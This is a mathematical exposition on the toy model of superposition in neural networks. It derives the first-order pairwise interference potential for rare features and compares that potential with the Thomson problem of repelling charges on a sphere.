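# Pairwise Interference Energies in the Toy Model of Superposition When Features Are Rare

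## The toy model and the particle comparison

Each layer of a neural network holds a list of numbers computed from the input. Researchers look in these numbers for features, which are properties of the input such as a dog's head in an image or a mention of Martin Luther King in a text. A layer with m numbers has room for only m directions at right angles to one another. Networks appear to record many more than m features, which is possible only if some of the features' directions overlap. Researchers call this arrangement superposition. It causes interference, meaning that when one feature is present, a readout of an overlapping feature also registers a little of it.

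In *Toy Models of Superposition*, Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022) built a very small network in which they knew the features in advance and could look at every feature's direction. When features were rare, the directions spread out into regular shapes, and the group compared the cause to an old physics problem about electric charges that repel each other on a sphere. The comparison is loose. They first call the network's loss "vaguely similar" to the physics problem, and the likeness appears only after several simplifications.

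### The network, its data and its loss

An input x is a list of n numbers, and each number x_i is one feature. The network multiplies x by a matrix W to get a hidden layer of m numbers, where m is smaller than n. Column i of W, written W_i, is the feature vector of feature i, which gives the direction and length with which the feature enters the hidden layer. If feature 1 is 0.5, feature 4 is 0.2 and the rest are zero, the hidden layer is 0.5·W_1 + 0.2·W_4.

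To rebuild the input, the network multiplies the hidden layer by the same matrix turned on its side, adds a constant b_i (the bias) to each output, and applies a ReLU, a function that replaces negative numbers with zero and leaves the others alone:

x′ = ReLU(WᵀWx + b)

Training adjusts only W and b. Elhage and colleagues chose to use one matrix for both encoding and decoding, and they explain that this leaves no doubt about which direction represents which feature.

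The data are synthetic. Each feature is zero with probability S, the sparsity, and otherwise takes a value drawn uniformly between 0 and 1, independently of the other features. The activation probability p is 1 − S, so rare features have small p. Elhage and colleagues call the uniform distribution arbitrary and say an exponential or power-law distribution would be just as natural.

The loss is the average squared error of the reconstruction, with a weight I_i, the importance, on each feature:

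L = average over x of Σ_i I_i (x_i − x′_i)²

The task would be trivial if m equalled n, because the network could copy its input. The interesting behaviour comes from making m smaller than n, which creates a bottleneck.

### Five features in a plane

Multiplying out WᵀWx shows what each output receives before the ReLU:

‖W_i‖² x_i + Σ_{j≠i} (W_i·W_j) x_j + b_i

The first term is the feature's own signal. The sum is interference from every other active feature, each weighted by its overlap g_ij = W_i·W_j. The Gram matrix WᵀW collects these inner products, with squared lengths on its diagonal and overlaps everywhere else. Rotating all the feature vectors together leaves it unchanged, so the loss depends on the vectors' lengths and the angles between them, but not on the choice of axes in the hidden layer.

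Feature vectors in two hidden dimensions can be drawn as arrows in a plane. A squared length near 1 means that the network stores the feature, and a squared length near 0 means that it has dropped it. Elhage and colleagues trained such networks on five features of unequal importance. When the features were dense, meaning active on most inputs, the two most important had perpendicular arrows of length 1 and the other three had no arrow. At 80% sparsity, four features had arrows, arranged in two antipodal pairs, meaning that the two arrows in each pair pointed in opposite directions. At 90%, all five features had arrows, which formed a pentagon.

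In a regular pentagon of unit arrows, each arrow has an overlap of 0.31 with each of its two neighbours, which lie 72° away, and of −0.81 with each of the two arrows 144° away. If only feature 1 is active, with the value 1, and the bias is zero, the five outputs before the ReLU are 1, 0.31, −0.81, −0.81 and 0.31. The ReLU turns the two negative numbers into zeros, which is correct for absent features. The two neighbours come out at 0.31 when they should be zero.

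A negative bias can fix this, but it also weakens the correct output. A bias of −0.31 on every output brings the neighbours to zero and cuts feature 1 from 1 to 0.69. With longer arrows, of squared length 1.45, and a bias of −0.45, an input of 1 gives an output of 1 and the neighbours stay at zero. But an input of 0.5 then gives only 0.28, and any input below 0.31 gives zero. Elhage and colleagues found a mild form of this compromise in their trained pentagons, with slightly negative biases and arrows that lie off the unit circle. The compromise seems to be common. In *Towards a mathematical theory of superposition*, Ivanitskiy, Jasper and colleagues (2026) compare several groups' experiments and note that the learned biases are close to a single small negative number shared by all features.

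### Why a linear model never gains from superposition

Removing the ReLU leaves a linear model, x′ = WᵀWx + b, whose loss has a simple form. The bias can cancel the average value of every feature, and because the features are independent, the cross terms in the squared error average to zero. Up to a constant factor, what remains is

L ∼ Σ_i I_i (1 − ‖W_i‖²)² + Σ_{i≠j} I_j (W_i·W_j)²

Elhage and colleagues call the first sum feature benefit. It is a penalty that shrinks to zero as a feature's squared length approaches 1, and the benefit is the reduction in that penalty. The second sum, interference, adds up the squared overlaps for every ordered pair of features. The constant factor is the variance of a single feature, p/3 − p²/4 for these data. Making features rarer therefore only rescales the loss, so the best linear solution is the same at every sparsity.

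The formula goes back to Saxe, McClelland and Ganguli (2013), who showed in *Exact solutions to the nonlinear dynamics of learning* that training a linear network with a hidden layer performs gradient descent on an energy with these same two parts. They described the second part as a "pairwise repulsive force". Because the overlap is squared, an overlap of −0.5 adds as much energy as one of +0.5, and two opposite vectors add as much as two identical ones. The force therefore pushes vectors apart only until they are perpendicular, and pulls them back if they go further.

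This is the obstacle to superposition in a linear model. The loss for five equally important features in two dimensions, with all I_i = 1, makes it concrete:

| Arrangement | Feature benefit | Interference | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two perpendicular unit vectors, three features dropped | 3 | 0 | 3 |
| Two antipodal pairs of unit vectors, one feature dropped | 1 | 4 | 5 |
| Pentagon of unit vectors | 0 | 7.5 | 7.5 |
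| Pentagon with squared lengths of 0.4 | 1.8 | 1.2 | 3 |

The unit pentagon has a high loss even though no five unit vectors in a plane have less total squared overlap. The survey *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026) gives the minimum for n unit vectors in m dimensions as n(n − m)/m, which is 7.5 here. Shrinking the pentagon lowers the loss to 3, the same as dropping three features, and no arrangement goes lower.

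A perfect linear model would need WᵀW to equal the n×n identity matrix, but WᵀW has rank at most m, and the squared distance from the identity to any matrix of rank at most m is at least n − m. Storing m features as perpendicular unit vectors and dropping the rest achieves this minimum. Shi and colleagues show that separate decoding directions do not help, since the same bound holds for every linear readout. So when all features matter equally, superposition in a linear model can match this solution, as the shrunken pentagon does, but cannot beat it. When importances differ, the best solution stores only the m most important features. This is close to principal component analysis, the standard method for compressing data linearly, as *The Persian Rug* (2024) also points out for a variant of the model with separate encoding and decoding matrices.

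An example from Shi and colleagues shows how the ReLU changes the outcome. Two features share one dimension, pointing in opposite directions, and each is 1 with probability p and 0 otherwise. With a ReLU on the output, the network makes no error when only one feature is active, because the interference with the other is negative and the ReLU sets it to zero. The network fails only when both are active, since the two signals then cancel in the hidden layer. The expected error is 2p², against p for storing one feature and dropping the other. Sharing the dimension therefore gives a lower error whenever p is below one half, and at p = 0.01 the error is fifty times smaller. The best linear readout of the same hidden layer leaves half of each feature's variance unexplained, however rare the features are.

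### The Thomson problem

In 1904 the physicist J. J. Thomson, who was working on a model of the atom, asked how a number of equal charges would arrange themselves on the surface of a sphere. The charges repel each other, so the question is which positions y_1, …, y_N on the unit sphere make the total electrostatic energy as small as possible:

E = Σ_{i<j} 1/‖y_i − y_j‖

The Thomson problem is easy to state but very hard to solve. Two charges sit at opposite poles, three form an equilateral triangle, four a regular tetrahedron, five a triangular bipyramid, six an octahedron and twelve an icosahedron. *On the Seven-particle Clusters of Lennard-Jones and Thomson* (Shen, 2026) proves that seven charges form a pentagonal bipyramid. *Energy minimization for eight points on the sphere* (Kryvonos, Liehr and Taylor, 2026) proves that eight form a square antiprism, which is a cube with one face twisted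 by 45° and the height adjusted. The proof was verified in the proof checker Lean. For most larger numbers, the best known arrangements come from computer searches and are unproven.

Kryvonos and colleagues consider a family of problems in which the energy of a pair is 1/distance^s, with s = 1 for real charges. The solutions for two, three, four, six and twelve points are the same for every positive s. For five points, the triangular bipyramid has the lowest energy up to s ≈ 15.05, and just beyond that a square pyramid does. Finding a triangle or a tetrahedron in a trained network is therefore weak evidence about the force that produced it, because many forces would give the same shape. Shapes that change with the force are better evidence.

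### The comparison and what it leaves open

Elhage and colleagues arrived at the comparison by grouping inputs by the number of active features, an approach they credit to their co-author Jared Kaplan. When features are rare enough, nearly every input has either no active feature or exactly one. An input with none adds nothing to the loss as long as no bias is positive. An input with one active feature i can cause an error in another output j only through the overlap W_i·W_j and the bias b_j, so the loss separates into contributions from pairs of features.

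"Toy Models of Superposition" then assumes, for simplicity, that all features are equally important, that a fixed number of them have length 1 and the others length 0, that every bias is zero, and that an active feature always has the value 1. Feature benefit is then constant, which leaves a sum over pairs of points on the unit sphere in m dimensions. The paper calls minimising this sum a generalized Thomson problem, with a "slightly unusual energy function". The claim to test is therefore that, when features are rare, the ReLU model's loss becomes a repulsion between points on a sphere.

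Elhage and colleagues are inconsistent about how seriously to take the particle comparison. Later in the paper, after finding that some trained networks form shapes that match Thomson solutions, including the square antiprism, they write that there is "a very real sense" in which the network solves a generalized Thomson problem. They also warn that some of the geometry seems "too elegant to be true" and may be partly a quirk of the toy model. Their earlier, weaker wording is a safer starting point because the two problems clearly differ. Thomson's problem fixes the number of charges and confines them to an ordinary sphere. In the network, training determines the number of stored features, the lengths of their vectors and the biases, and the sphere can have any number of dimensions. The force also differs because the ReLU prevents negative overlaps from adding to the loss.

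One remaining question is what the repulsive potential is when the biases are nonzero and feature values vary between 0 and 1. The simplified version gives the potential only for one special case. The exact form matters because the details of a force can change which arrangement has the lowest energy, as in the example of five charges.

A sum over pairs no longer describes the loss once inputs with two or more active features matter. A small p does not by itself rule this out, because the average number of active features is np. A network with 400 features, each active on one input in a hundred, has four active at a time on average. *Dynamical versus Bayesian Phase Transitions in a Toy Model of Superposition* (2023) avoids this problem by giving every input exactly one active feature, and Basu Roy Chowdhury and Weiner (2026), in *Effects of sparsity and superposition on loss in simple autoencoders*,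 prove bounds on the loss that are tight when features are very rare. Neither describes a network that typically has four features active.

Trained networks may not obey the potential, because a formula for the lowest loss predicts a trained network only if training reaches that loss. Even with five features in a plane, Elhage and colleagues had to train each network several times and keep the best run. They wrote that it was "very unclear" what carries over from these toy networks to real ones.

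## Deriving the pairwise sum from the full loss

Elhage and colleagues wrote their split of the loss by number of active features as

L = Sⁿ L_0 + (1 − S) Sⁿ⁻¹ L_1 + … + (1 − S)ⁿ L_n

where L_k adds up the expected losses of all patterns with exactly k active features. For a large network this split is awkward, because S has to be extremely close to 1 before L_0 and L_1 carry most of the weight. With 400 features and p = 0.01, only about 9% of inputs have no active feature or just one. Sorting the same sum by powers of p instead gives an exact expansion, and its first two orders contain the sum over pairs.

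### Regrouping the loss by powers of p

Let B be a set of features, and let ℓ_B be the expected loss when exactly the features in B are active, averaged over their values. That pattern has probability p^|B| (1 − p)^(n−|B|), where |B| is the number of features in B. With only two features the loss is

L = (1 − p)² ℓ_∅ + p(1 − p)(ℓ_1 + ℓ_2) + p² ℓ_12

and multiplying out the brackets gives

L = ℓ_∅ + p(ℓ_1 + ℓ_2 − 2ℓ_∅) + p²(ℓ_12 − ℓ_1 − ℓ_2 + ℓ_∅)

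The same step works for any n. Each feature outside B supplies a factor 1 − p, and multiplying out means choosing either 1 or −p from every such factor. If C is the set of features for which the choice is −p, the resulting term is (−1)^|C| p^(|B|+|C|) ℓ_B. Collecting all the terms in which B and C together make up the same set A gives

L = Σ_A p^|A| D_A, with D_A = Σ_{B⊆A} (−1)^(|A|−|B|) ℓ_B

This is exact for every p between 0 and 1. The coefficient D_i is ℓ_i − ℓ_∅, the change in loss when feature i becomes active in an otherwise empty input. D_ij is the change in loss when features i and j both become active, minus their separate changes D_i and D_j.

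We can check this with the example from Shi and colleagues, in which two features that each take the value 1 or 0 share one dimension. For an antipodal pair, ℓ_∅, ℓ_1 and ℓ_2 are all zero and ℓ_12 = 2, so D_12 = 2 and the loss is 2p². If the network drops feature 2, then ℓ_2 = 1 and ℓ_12 = 1, so D_2 = 1, D_12 = 0 and the loss is p. Both losses agree with direct calculation.

D_12 vanishes for the dropped feature for a general reason. The error in output k depends only on feature k and the features that overlap with it, so if A contains any other feature, output k's contributions to D_A cancel in pairs. Take 400 features with uniform values, arranged as 200 antipodal pairs on 200 perpendicular lines, with unit lengths and zero biases. At p = 0.01 an average input has np = 4 active features, yet the loss is exactly 200·p²/3, or about 0.0067, with no terms in p³ or beyond. So np can overstate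 how much the higher orders matter. Their importance depends on how many active features overlap with a given output, which is small here because each feature overlaps with only one other.

### The zero-input term

When no feature is active, output i equals max(b_i, 0) and should be zero. With equal importances the term of order zero is therefore

D_∅ = Σ_i max(b_i, 0)²

It carries no factor of p, while everything a positive bias can gain does. Consider a feature of squared length w ≤ 1 that overlaps with nothing. With a positive bias b, its output contributes exactly

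b² − p(1 − w)b + p(1 − w)²/3

to the loss. The best bias is p(1 − w)/2, and it lowers the loss by p²(1 − w)²/4. At p = 0.01 that bias is at most 0.005, whereas a bias of 0.1 would add 0.01 to the loss, three times the cost of dropping the feature altogether. Positive overlaps make a positive bias worse. Negative overlaps soften its cost, but only by an amount of order p·b². So positive biases are at most of order p, and what they gain is of order p². To first order in p one can set b_i ≤ 0 for every feature, and then ℓ_∅ = 0 and D_i = ℓ_i.

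### One active feature

Suppose that only feature i is active, with value x. Output i receives ‖W_i‖²x + b_i before the ReLU and should equal x. Every other output k receives g_ki x + b_k and should equal zero. Averaging over x, which is uniform between 0 and 1, gives

ℓ_i = ∫₀¹ (x − ReLU(‖W_i‖²x + b_i))² dx + Σ_{k≠i} ∫₀¹ ReLU(g_ki x + b_k)² dx

The integrals under the sum are easy. Write g for g_ki and b for b_k, with b ≤ 0. If g ≤ −b, the input to the ReLU never rises above zero and the integral is zero. If g > −b, it is positive only for x above −b/g. Substituting u = gx + b turns the integral into (1/g)∫u² du, with u running from 0 to g + b. The result is the pair energy:

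E(g, b) = (g + b)³/(3g) if g > −b, and 0 otherwise

With zero bias, this is g²/3 for a positive overlap and zero for a negative one. In the linear model, the loss was the same for both signs.

The remaining integral is the feature's own reconstruction error, R(w, b), with w = ‖W_i‖². Inputs below −b/w produce an output of zero, so each of them costs x². Above that point the error is (1 − w)x − b. Squaring and adding the two stretches gives, for w > −b,

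R(w, b) = ⅓[(1 − w)² − 3(1 − w)b + 3b² + b³/w² + b³/w]

If w ≤ −b, the output is always zero and R = 1/3, the loss from dropping the feature. At zero bias, R is (1 − w)²/3, which is the feature-benefit term of the linear model multiplied by one third. A unit vector with bias b has R = b² + 2b³/3, which is about 0.009 when b = −0.1.

Putting the pieces together, the loss to first order is

L ≈ p [Σ_i R(‖W_i‖², b_i) + Σ_{i≠k} E(g_ki, b_k)]

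Each overlap appears twice in the second sum, because feature i can disturb output k and feature k can disturb output i. If both outputs have the same bias, the pair contributes 2E(g, b).

For the pentagon of unit arrows with zero bias, each feature has two neighbours at an overlap of 0.31, and each neighbour contributes 0.032 to the coefficient of p in the loss. A bias of −0.1 cuts that to 0.010 per neighbour, which lowers the interference by 0.044 per feature but raises the feature's own error by 0.009. Adjusting the arrows' lengths as well reduces the loss further. The table gives the coefficient of p for several ways of handling five features in two dimensions.

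| Arrangement | Own error | Interference | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two perpendicular unit vectors, three features dropped | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Two antipodal pairs of unit vectors, one feature dropped | 0.333 | 0 | 0.333 |
| Pentagon of unit vectors, zero bias | 0 | 0.318 | 0.318 |
| Pentagon with squared length 1.37 and bias −0.28 | 0.057 | 0.022 | 0.079 |

The unit pentagon did worst in the linear model, but here it has a slightly lower loss than the two antipodal pairs, even without a bias. The adjusted pentagon has a quarter of the antipodal pairs' loss.

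### Agreement with the closed formula for one-active data

The lengths and bias in the last row come from *Dynamical versus Bayesian Phase Transitions in a Toy Model of Superposition*, where each input has a single active feature, picked at random from the n, with a uniform value between 0 and 1. The loss for such data is L = H/(3n), and the paper calls H the TMS potential, after the initials of the toy model. For biases at or below zero, with the indices renamed to match the notation here, H is the sum over all features k of two parts:

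- (g_ki + b_k)³/g_ki for every other feature i whose overlap with k exceeds −b_k;
- (1 − w)² − 3(1 − w)b_k + 3b_k² + b_k³/w² + b_k³/w for the feature itself, with w = ‖W_k‖², or 1 if w ≤ −b_k.

Dividing these by 3 gives E and R term by term, so H/3 equals the bracket in the first-order loss. The factor 1/n is the probability that a given feature is active in one-active data. For independent features that probability is p, so the first-order loss is pH/3, which is np times the loss for one-active data.

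The published values agree with this. For five features in two dimensions, the paper lists a loss of 0.06667 for two antipodal pairs and 0.01583 for the pentagon. Multiplying by five gives 0.333 and 0.079, as in the table. For six features, the best regular hexagon has vectors of length 1.32 and a bias of −0.62. Each feature's own error of 0.0357 and its interference of 0.0125 add up to the listed 0.0482.

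The match fails when some biases are positive, because the coefficient of p for independent features is then Σ_i (ℓ_i − ℓ_∅), whereas the loss on one-active data averages ℓ_i without subtracting ℓ_∅. The two sums over i differ by nΣ_i b_i², taken over the features with positive biases. This difference affects features that the network does not store.

### Fixed values and varying values

When x is fixed at 1, as in the simplified version by Elhage and colleagues, an active feature contributes

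(1 − ReLU(‖W_i‖² + b_i))² + Σ_{k≠i} ReLU(g_ki + b_k)²

With zero biases, this is the same function as before multiplied by 3. The pair term is g² for positive overlaps instead of g²/3, and the own error is (1 − w)² instead of (1 − w)²/3. Any distribution of positive values gives the same function up to a constant factor, which is the average of x². So the zero-bias comparison with charges on a sphere does not depend on the choice x = 1.

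Negative biases make a difference. If every active feature has the value 1, the network can make output i exactly right by choosing ‖W_i‖² + b_i = 1, and it outputs zero for every neighbour whose overlap is at most −b. If n distinct points lie on a circle of radius r and every bias is 1 − r², the active feature has no error, and a neighbour at angle θ has none as long as r²(1 − cos θ) ≥ 1. A large enough radius satisfies this for any arrangement of distinct points. So when lengths and biases are free, the points no longer repel each other, because the first-order loss can be zero wherever they sit.

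Henighan, Carter and colleagues (2023) reached a related conclusion in *Superposition, Memorization, and Double Descent*. They trained the same kind of network on small sets of inputs, each rescaled to length 1, and studied how it memorised them. They note that with unlimited numerical precision, the model can memorise any number of perpendicular unit-length inputs by placing their hidden vectors in a regular polygon. Inputs with a single active feature of value 1 are a special case of these.

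However, the solution is sensitive to small changes in the input. A polygon with 100 corners needs a squared length of about 507 and a bias of about −506, so an input of 0.99 gives an output of zero. If values vary between 0 and 1, large lengths and large negative biases increase the loss because they set the output to zero over most of that range. The variation in x therefore maintains a repulsion between the points in the full problem, and this repulsion enters through the cubic in E(g, b).

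The best hexagon depends on the distribution of feature values. Neubauer and Assis, in *toy models of superposition 2*, trained networks with six features and two hidden dimensions on data in which every active feature has the value 1. For the sparsest data, the best solution was a hexagon with vectors of length √2 and biases of −1. Each neighbouring overlap is exactly 1, so the bias cancels it and the loss is zero. They were puzzled that this differed from the hexagon in the one-active paper, and they quote Zhongtian Chen, who co-wrote that paper and explained that their solution lies on a boundary where the potential is not smooth. The different distribution of values is a simpler explanation. When values are uniform, their hexagon outputs zero for an input x below one half and 2x − 1 above it. Its loss per feature is 1/12, or 0.083, against 0.048 for the hexagon with shorter vectors and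 a weaker bias.

### The best arrangement stops depending on p

At first order, p appears in the loss only as a prefactor, so halving p halves the loss of every arrangement and leaves their ranking unchanged. The best lengths, angles and biases minimise H, which does not contain p. For five features in a plane, the bias of the best pentagon is −0.28 whether p is one in a thousand or one in a million. The benefit and harm of a negative bias both arise only on inputs with an active feature, so they shrink together as features become rarer.

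The linear model has this property at every sparsity. In the ReLU model it holds only in the limit of small p, and the function that remains rewards superposition instead of penalising it. The example of two features sharing one dimension showed this, and *Emergent phases of superposition* (Guo, Liu and Gore, 2026) makes the same point for any m. If a network stores m features along perpendicular axes, adding one more opposite an existing feature lowers the loss by an amount of order p and raises it by only an amount of order p². For small p, the network therefore always does better with at least some superposition.

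If n is at most 2m, antipodal pairs can hold every feature with no first-order loss, and the terms in p² determine which of the arrangements with zero first-order loss has the lowest total loss. With more than 2m features, the first-order loss cannot be zero. Zero own error requires unit length and zero bias, zero interference then requires that no overlap be positive, and m dimensions can hold at most 2m such vectors.

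Basu Roy Chowdhury and Weiner found similar behaviour in a related network that has an odd power, t^a, in place of the ReLU, no bias, and feature values symmetric around zero. They measure how much a network improves on always answering zero. If no feature vectors overlap, the best improvement is a constant times p·m for every p. If overlaps are allowed and there are more than m^a features, it is of order p·m^a as long as p is below about m^(−a). At that threshold, a network that stores m^a features has one active at a time on average. Above it, their upper and lower bounds no longer match. In their numerical optimisation, with a cubic activation, 6,000 features and 10 or 15 hidden dimensions, the improvement also grows in proportion to p when p is small. The result gives only the size of the loss, up to constants, and not the arrangement of the feature vectors. It supports the view that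 p acts as a prefactor only when few stored features are active together.

### Features with unequal frequency or importance

The expansion carries over when feature i has its own activation probability p_i and importance I_i. The power p^|A| becomes the product of the probabilities of the features in A, and the error in each output carries that feature's importance. Feature i's own error then has the weight I_i p_i, and the energy of a pair becomes

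I_k p_i E(g_ki, b_k) + I_i p_k E(g_ki, b_i)

Each part uses the probability of the feature that causes the disturbance and the importance of the feature whose output is disturbed. The two parts can be very unequal even though the overlap is the same. For example, suppose two equally important features have unit vectors with an overlap of 0.31 and zero biases, and feature i is active on 5% of inputs while feature k is active on 0.5%. Ten elevenths of the pair energy is then error in the output of feature k.

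This can make dropping a rare feature better than storing it. Dropping feature k adds p_k/3 = 0.00167 to the loss, while storing it next to the common feature adds 0.00175 in interference. A bias of −0.1 on only the rare feature's output lowers the total for storing it to 0.00070, including the error the bias adds to the feature's own reconstruction, so storing it becomes the better option.

Collecting everything that concerns output k gives

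I_k [p_k R(‖W_k‖², b_k) + Σ_{i≠k} p_i E(g_ki, b_k)]

For given feature vectors, the best bias for feature k therefore depends on how frequent the other features are relative to k, not on the importance of k. Importance affects the solution only through the vectors. Even when the features are unequal, multiplying all the probabilities by the same factor does not change the solution at first order.

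### The bias of a feature that the network does not store

If W_j = 0, output j is the constant max(b_j, 0). The constant that minimizes the expected squared error is the feature's mean. For independent features with uniform values, this mean is p/2, which is also the bias that follows from the zero-input term with w = 0. Elhage and colleagues found such biases in a trained network with 20 features and 5 hidden dimensions that stored only the top five features. Each dropped feature had a positive bias equal to its expected value.

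In one-active data every feature is active with probability 1/n, so its mean is 1/(2n), which is the positive bias in *Dynamical versus Bayesian Phase Transitions*. The gain from this bias stays significant, unlike for rare independent features, because n is fixed and there are no empty inputs to add to the loss. With six features, a pentagon whose sixth feature has a negative bias has a loss of 0.06874. Setting the sixth bias to 1/12 lowers this by 10%, to 0.06180. The paper lists the two as separate solutions and writes the second as 5⁺. For independent features at p = 0.01, the same change lowers the pentagon's first-order loss by only 0.6%, since the gain is p²/4 while the loss is proportional to p. One-active data therefore approximate the limit of rare features well when comparing stored features, but they overstate the gain from a positive bias on a dropped one.

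Training often misses even the small gain available. Guo and colleagues showed that, for any distribution of values, the best bias for a dropped feature is p times the mean value of the feature when active, but they found that trained networks usually end with negative biases there. Once the bias is below zero and the vector has vanished, the output is zero for every input, so a small change in the bias doesn't affect the loss and gradient descent doesn't move it. With 10,000 features and an average of 50 active, the missed gain is about 0.4% of the dropped feature's loss.

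## What the repulsive potential looks like

The pair energy E(g, b) is the loss that one active feature causes in the output of one other feature. Its shape determines how closely feature vectors resemble charges. The repulsion it produces differs from the repulsion between charges at both long and short range. *Math for AI safety* (2026), an introduction for mathematicians, supports the comparison with charges on the grounds that regular polytopes appear in the solutions to both problems, but many other forces also produce regular polytopes.

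### A force with a cutoff and a soft core

Write t = −b for the size of the negative bias. The pair energy is then

E = (g − t)³/(3g) if g > t, and 0 otherwise

The energy is zero up to the threshold t, so two feature vectors with a small or negative overlap exert no force on each other. Just above the threshold, the energy is close to (g − t)³/(3t). It grows as a cube because an overlap slightly above t disturbs the output only when the active feature's value x is close to 1. The share of such inputs grows in proportion to g − t, and the squared error on them grows as (g − t)². Far above the threshold, the energy approaches the quadratic g²/3 − gt + t². With zero bias, the force starts when the angle between the vectors falls below 90°.

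Two charges on the unit sphere at an angle θ are 2 sin(θ/2) apart, so their Coulomb energy is 1/(2 sin(θ/2)). The table compares this with the energy of two unit feature vectors, 2E(cos θ, b).

| Angle | Two charges | Two features, zero bias | Two features, bias −0.3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0° | infinite | 0.667 | 0.229 |
| 30° | 1.93 | 0.500 | 0.140 |
| 60° | 1.00 | 0.167 | 0.011 |
| 90° | 0.71 | 0 | 0 |
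| 120° | 0.58 | 0 | 0 |
| 180° | 0.50 | 0 | 0 |

Every pair of charges contributes to the Coulomb energy, however far apart the two are. In *Certified Improvements to Best-Known Thomson-Problem Configurations*, Shao, Wang and colleagues (2026) sum 3.1 million nonzero terms for 2,502 charges. In the network most terms can be zero, so many arrangements are tied. Three charges on a circle form an equilateral triangle, with an energy of 1.73. The energy is 1.91 if two of them sit at opposite ends of a diameter and the third halfway between. For three feature vectors in a plane, both arrangements have zero first-order loss, as does any other arrangement in which no angle is below 90°. Elhage and colleagues call the equilateral triangle the optimal strategy for three equal features, but its one-active loss is no lower than that of these other arrangements. Any preference for it has to come from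 terms in p².

The two potentials differ just as much at short range. The Coulomb energy diverges at contact, which keeps charges evenly spaced. In the configurations of Shao and colleagues, the closest two charges are about 0.96ℓ apart, where ℓ is the side of a square whose area is one charge's share of the sphere. The energy of two feature vectors stays finite at contact, and the force between them vanishes there. With unit lengths and zero bias, the sideways force is (2/3) sin 2θ, which is strongest at 45° and weakens as the vectors come closer than that.

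Suppose two fixed unit vectors are 60° apart and a third lies between them, with all biases at zero. The third vector has its highest energy in the middle of the gap, 2/3·(0.75 + 0.75) = 1, so it slides onto one of its neighbours, where the energy is 2/3·(1 + 0.25) = 0.83. A charge in the same position would settle in the middle. The vector behaves the same way in any gap narrower than 90°. A strong enough negative bias makes the middle stable. In the 60° gap, the middle is still unstable at a bias of −0.3 but stable at −0.6.

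The energy at contact is finite, and it can be compared with the loss from dropping a feature, which is 1/3. Two unit vectors with zero bias have a higher loss than that when the angle between them is less than 45°. But two features can point in the same direction with no more loss than dropping one of them if their vectors are shorter. When both have a squared length of one half, each output is half the value of whichever feature is active, and the total loss is again 1/3. In Thomson's problem, every charge must stay on the sphere at full strength, so neither option is available.

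The one-sidedness comes from the ReLU. In the odd-power network of Basu Roy Chowdhury and Weiner, a disturbed output equals (g·x)^a, so its average squared error is proportional to g^(2a) and is the same for positive and negative overlaps. With a cubic activation the energy is proportional to g⁶, so an overlap of −0.8 gives the same energy as one of +0.8, and about 360 times the energy of one of 0.3. An antipodal pair therefore has the same energy as two identical vectors. The power, rather than a bias, suppresses small overlaps. Their proof that such a network can reach a low loss uses vectors whose overlaps are all small in magnitude, whatever their sign. Shi and colleagues give another example of how the arrangement of features depends on the repulsion between them. A quadratic objective studied by Scherlis and colleagues favours one large block of overlapping features in cases where the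 ReLU model forms several small polytopes.

### Six features in a plane

Six equal features in two hidden dimensions make a good test because the best arrangement depends on how much of the potential one keeps. The three candidates are a square that stores four features and drops two, a pentagon that stores five and drops one, and a hexagon that stores all six. The table gives H, the potential from *Dynamical versus Bayesian Phase Transitions in a Toy Model of Superposition*, which is three times the coefficient of p in the first-order loss. Each dropped feature adds 1 to H.

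| What may vary | Square, two dropped | Pentagon, one dropped | Hexagon |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing: unit lengths, zero biases | 2 | 1.955 | 3 |
| Lengths, with zero biases | 2 | 1.802 | 2 |
| Lengths and biases | 2 | 1.237 | 0.867 |

The version with fixed charges ranks the hexagon last. The full version ranks it first, with less than half the loss of the square.

In the top row, a stored feature has no error of its own, and each neighbour at angle 2π/k adds cos²(2π/k) to H. The pentagon drops one feature, which adds 1, and its five stored features have two neighbours each, so H = 1 + 10·cos² 72° = 1.955. The hexagon stores all six features, so H = 12·cos² 60° = 3. The square has no interference, so H = 2 from the two features it drops.

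If the vectors' lengths can vary, a stored feature with squared length w contributes a loss of (1 − w)² + 2w²c², where c is the cosine of the angle to a neighbour. This is smallest at w = 1/(1 + 2c²), which is 0.840 for the pentagon and 0.667 for the hexagon. Shrinking the vectors weakens the interference but also makes the outputs too small. The hexagon's loss, summed over its six features, falls from 3 to 2, which ties it with the square.

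A free bias makes the vectors grow instead. The next table recomputes the bottom row from the lengths and biases that the paper lists.

| | Pentagon | Hexagon |
|---|---|---|
| Squared length | 1.370 | 1.744 |
| Bias | −0.282 | −0.618 |
| Overlap with each neighbour | 0.423 | 0.872 |
| Own error per stored feature | 0.034 | 0.107 |
| Interference per stored feature | 0.013 | 0.037 |
| Sum over stored features | 0.237 | 0.867 |
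| Dropped features | 1 | 0 |
| H | 1.237 | 0.867 |

The longer vectors only partly make up for the negative bias, because length multiplies the signal while the bias subtracts a constant, so the two cancel at only one value of x. In the hexagon, an active feature of value x produces the output 1.744x − 0.618, which is correct at x = 0.83, too large above that, too small below it, and zero when x is under 0.35. A neighbouring output receives 0.872x − 0.618, which is positive only when x exceeds 0.71 and reaches at most about 0.25. In the pentagon, the active output is correct at x = 0.76 and zero below 0.21.

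With zero biases the best squared length is never above 1, so squared lengths above 1 indicate that biases are doing the filtering. This may explain a result in *From Geometric Recovery to Causal Validation* (2026), where the mean squared length in one trained toy network was about 1.40 and each feature overlapped slightly with very many others. The potential predicts lengths of this size for crowded vectors with negative biases. The paper checked the lengths because its measure of how much of a dimension each feature occupies could not distinguish this packing from dropped features. It leaves open whether anyone has described the packing before.

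The bias also shortens the range of the force. When all vectors have squared length w and bias −βw, two of them interfere only if the cosine of the angle between them exceeds β. This limit is 90° with no bias, 78° in the best pentagon, where neighbours are 72° apart, and 69° in the best hexagon, where they are 60° apart. Both polygons thus end up with neighbours slightly inside the range of the force. With this notation the cost of a stored feature becomes a quadratic in w:

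1 − Aw + Bw², with A = (1 − β)²(2 + β) and B = (1 − β)³ + Σ (c_j − β)³/c_j

The sum runs over the neighbours whose cosine c_j exceeds β. The best squared length is A/(2B), which gives a loss of 1 − A²/(4B), so finding the best regular polygon only requires a search over β. For the pentagon, β = 0.206, A = 1.391 and B = 0.508, which again gives w = 1.370 and a loss of 0.047 per feature.

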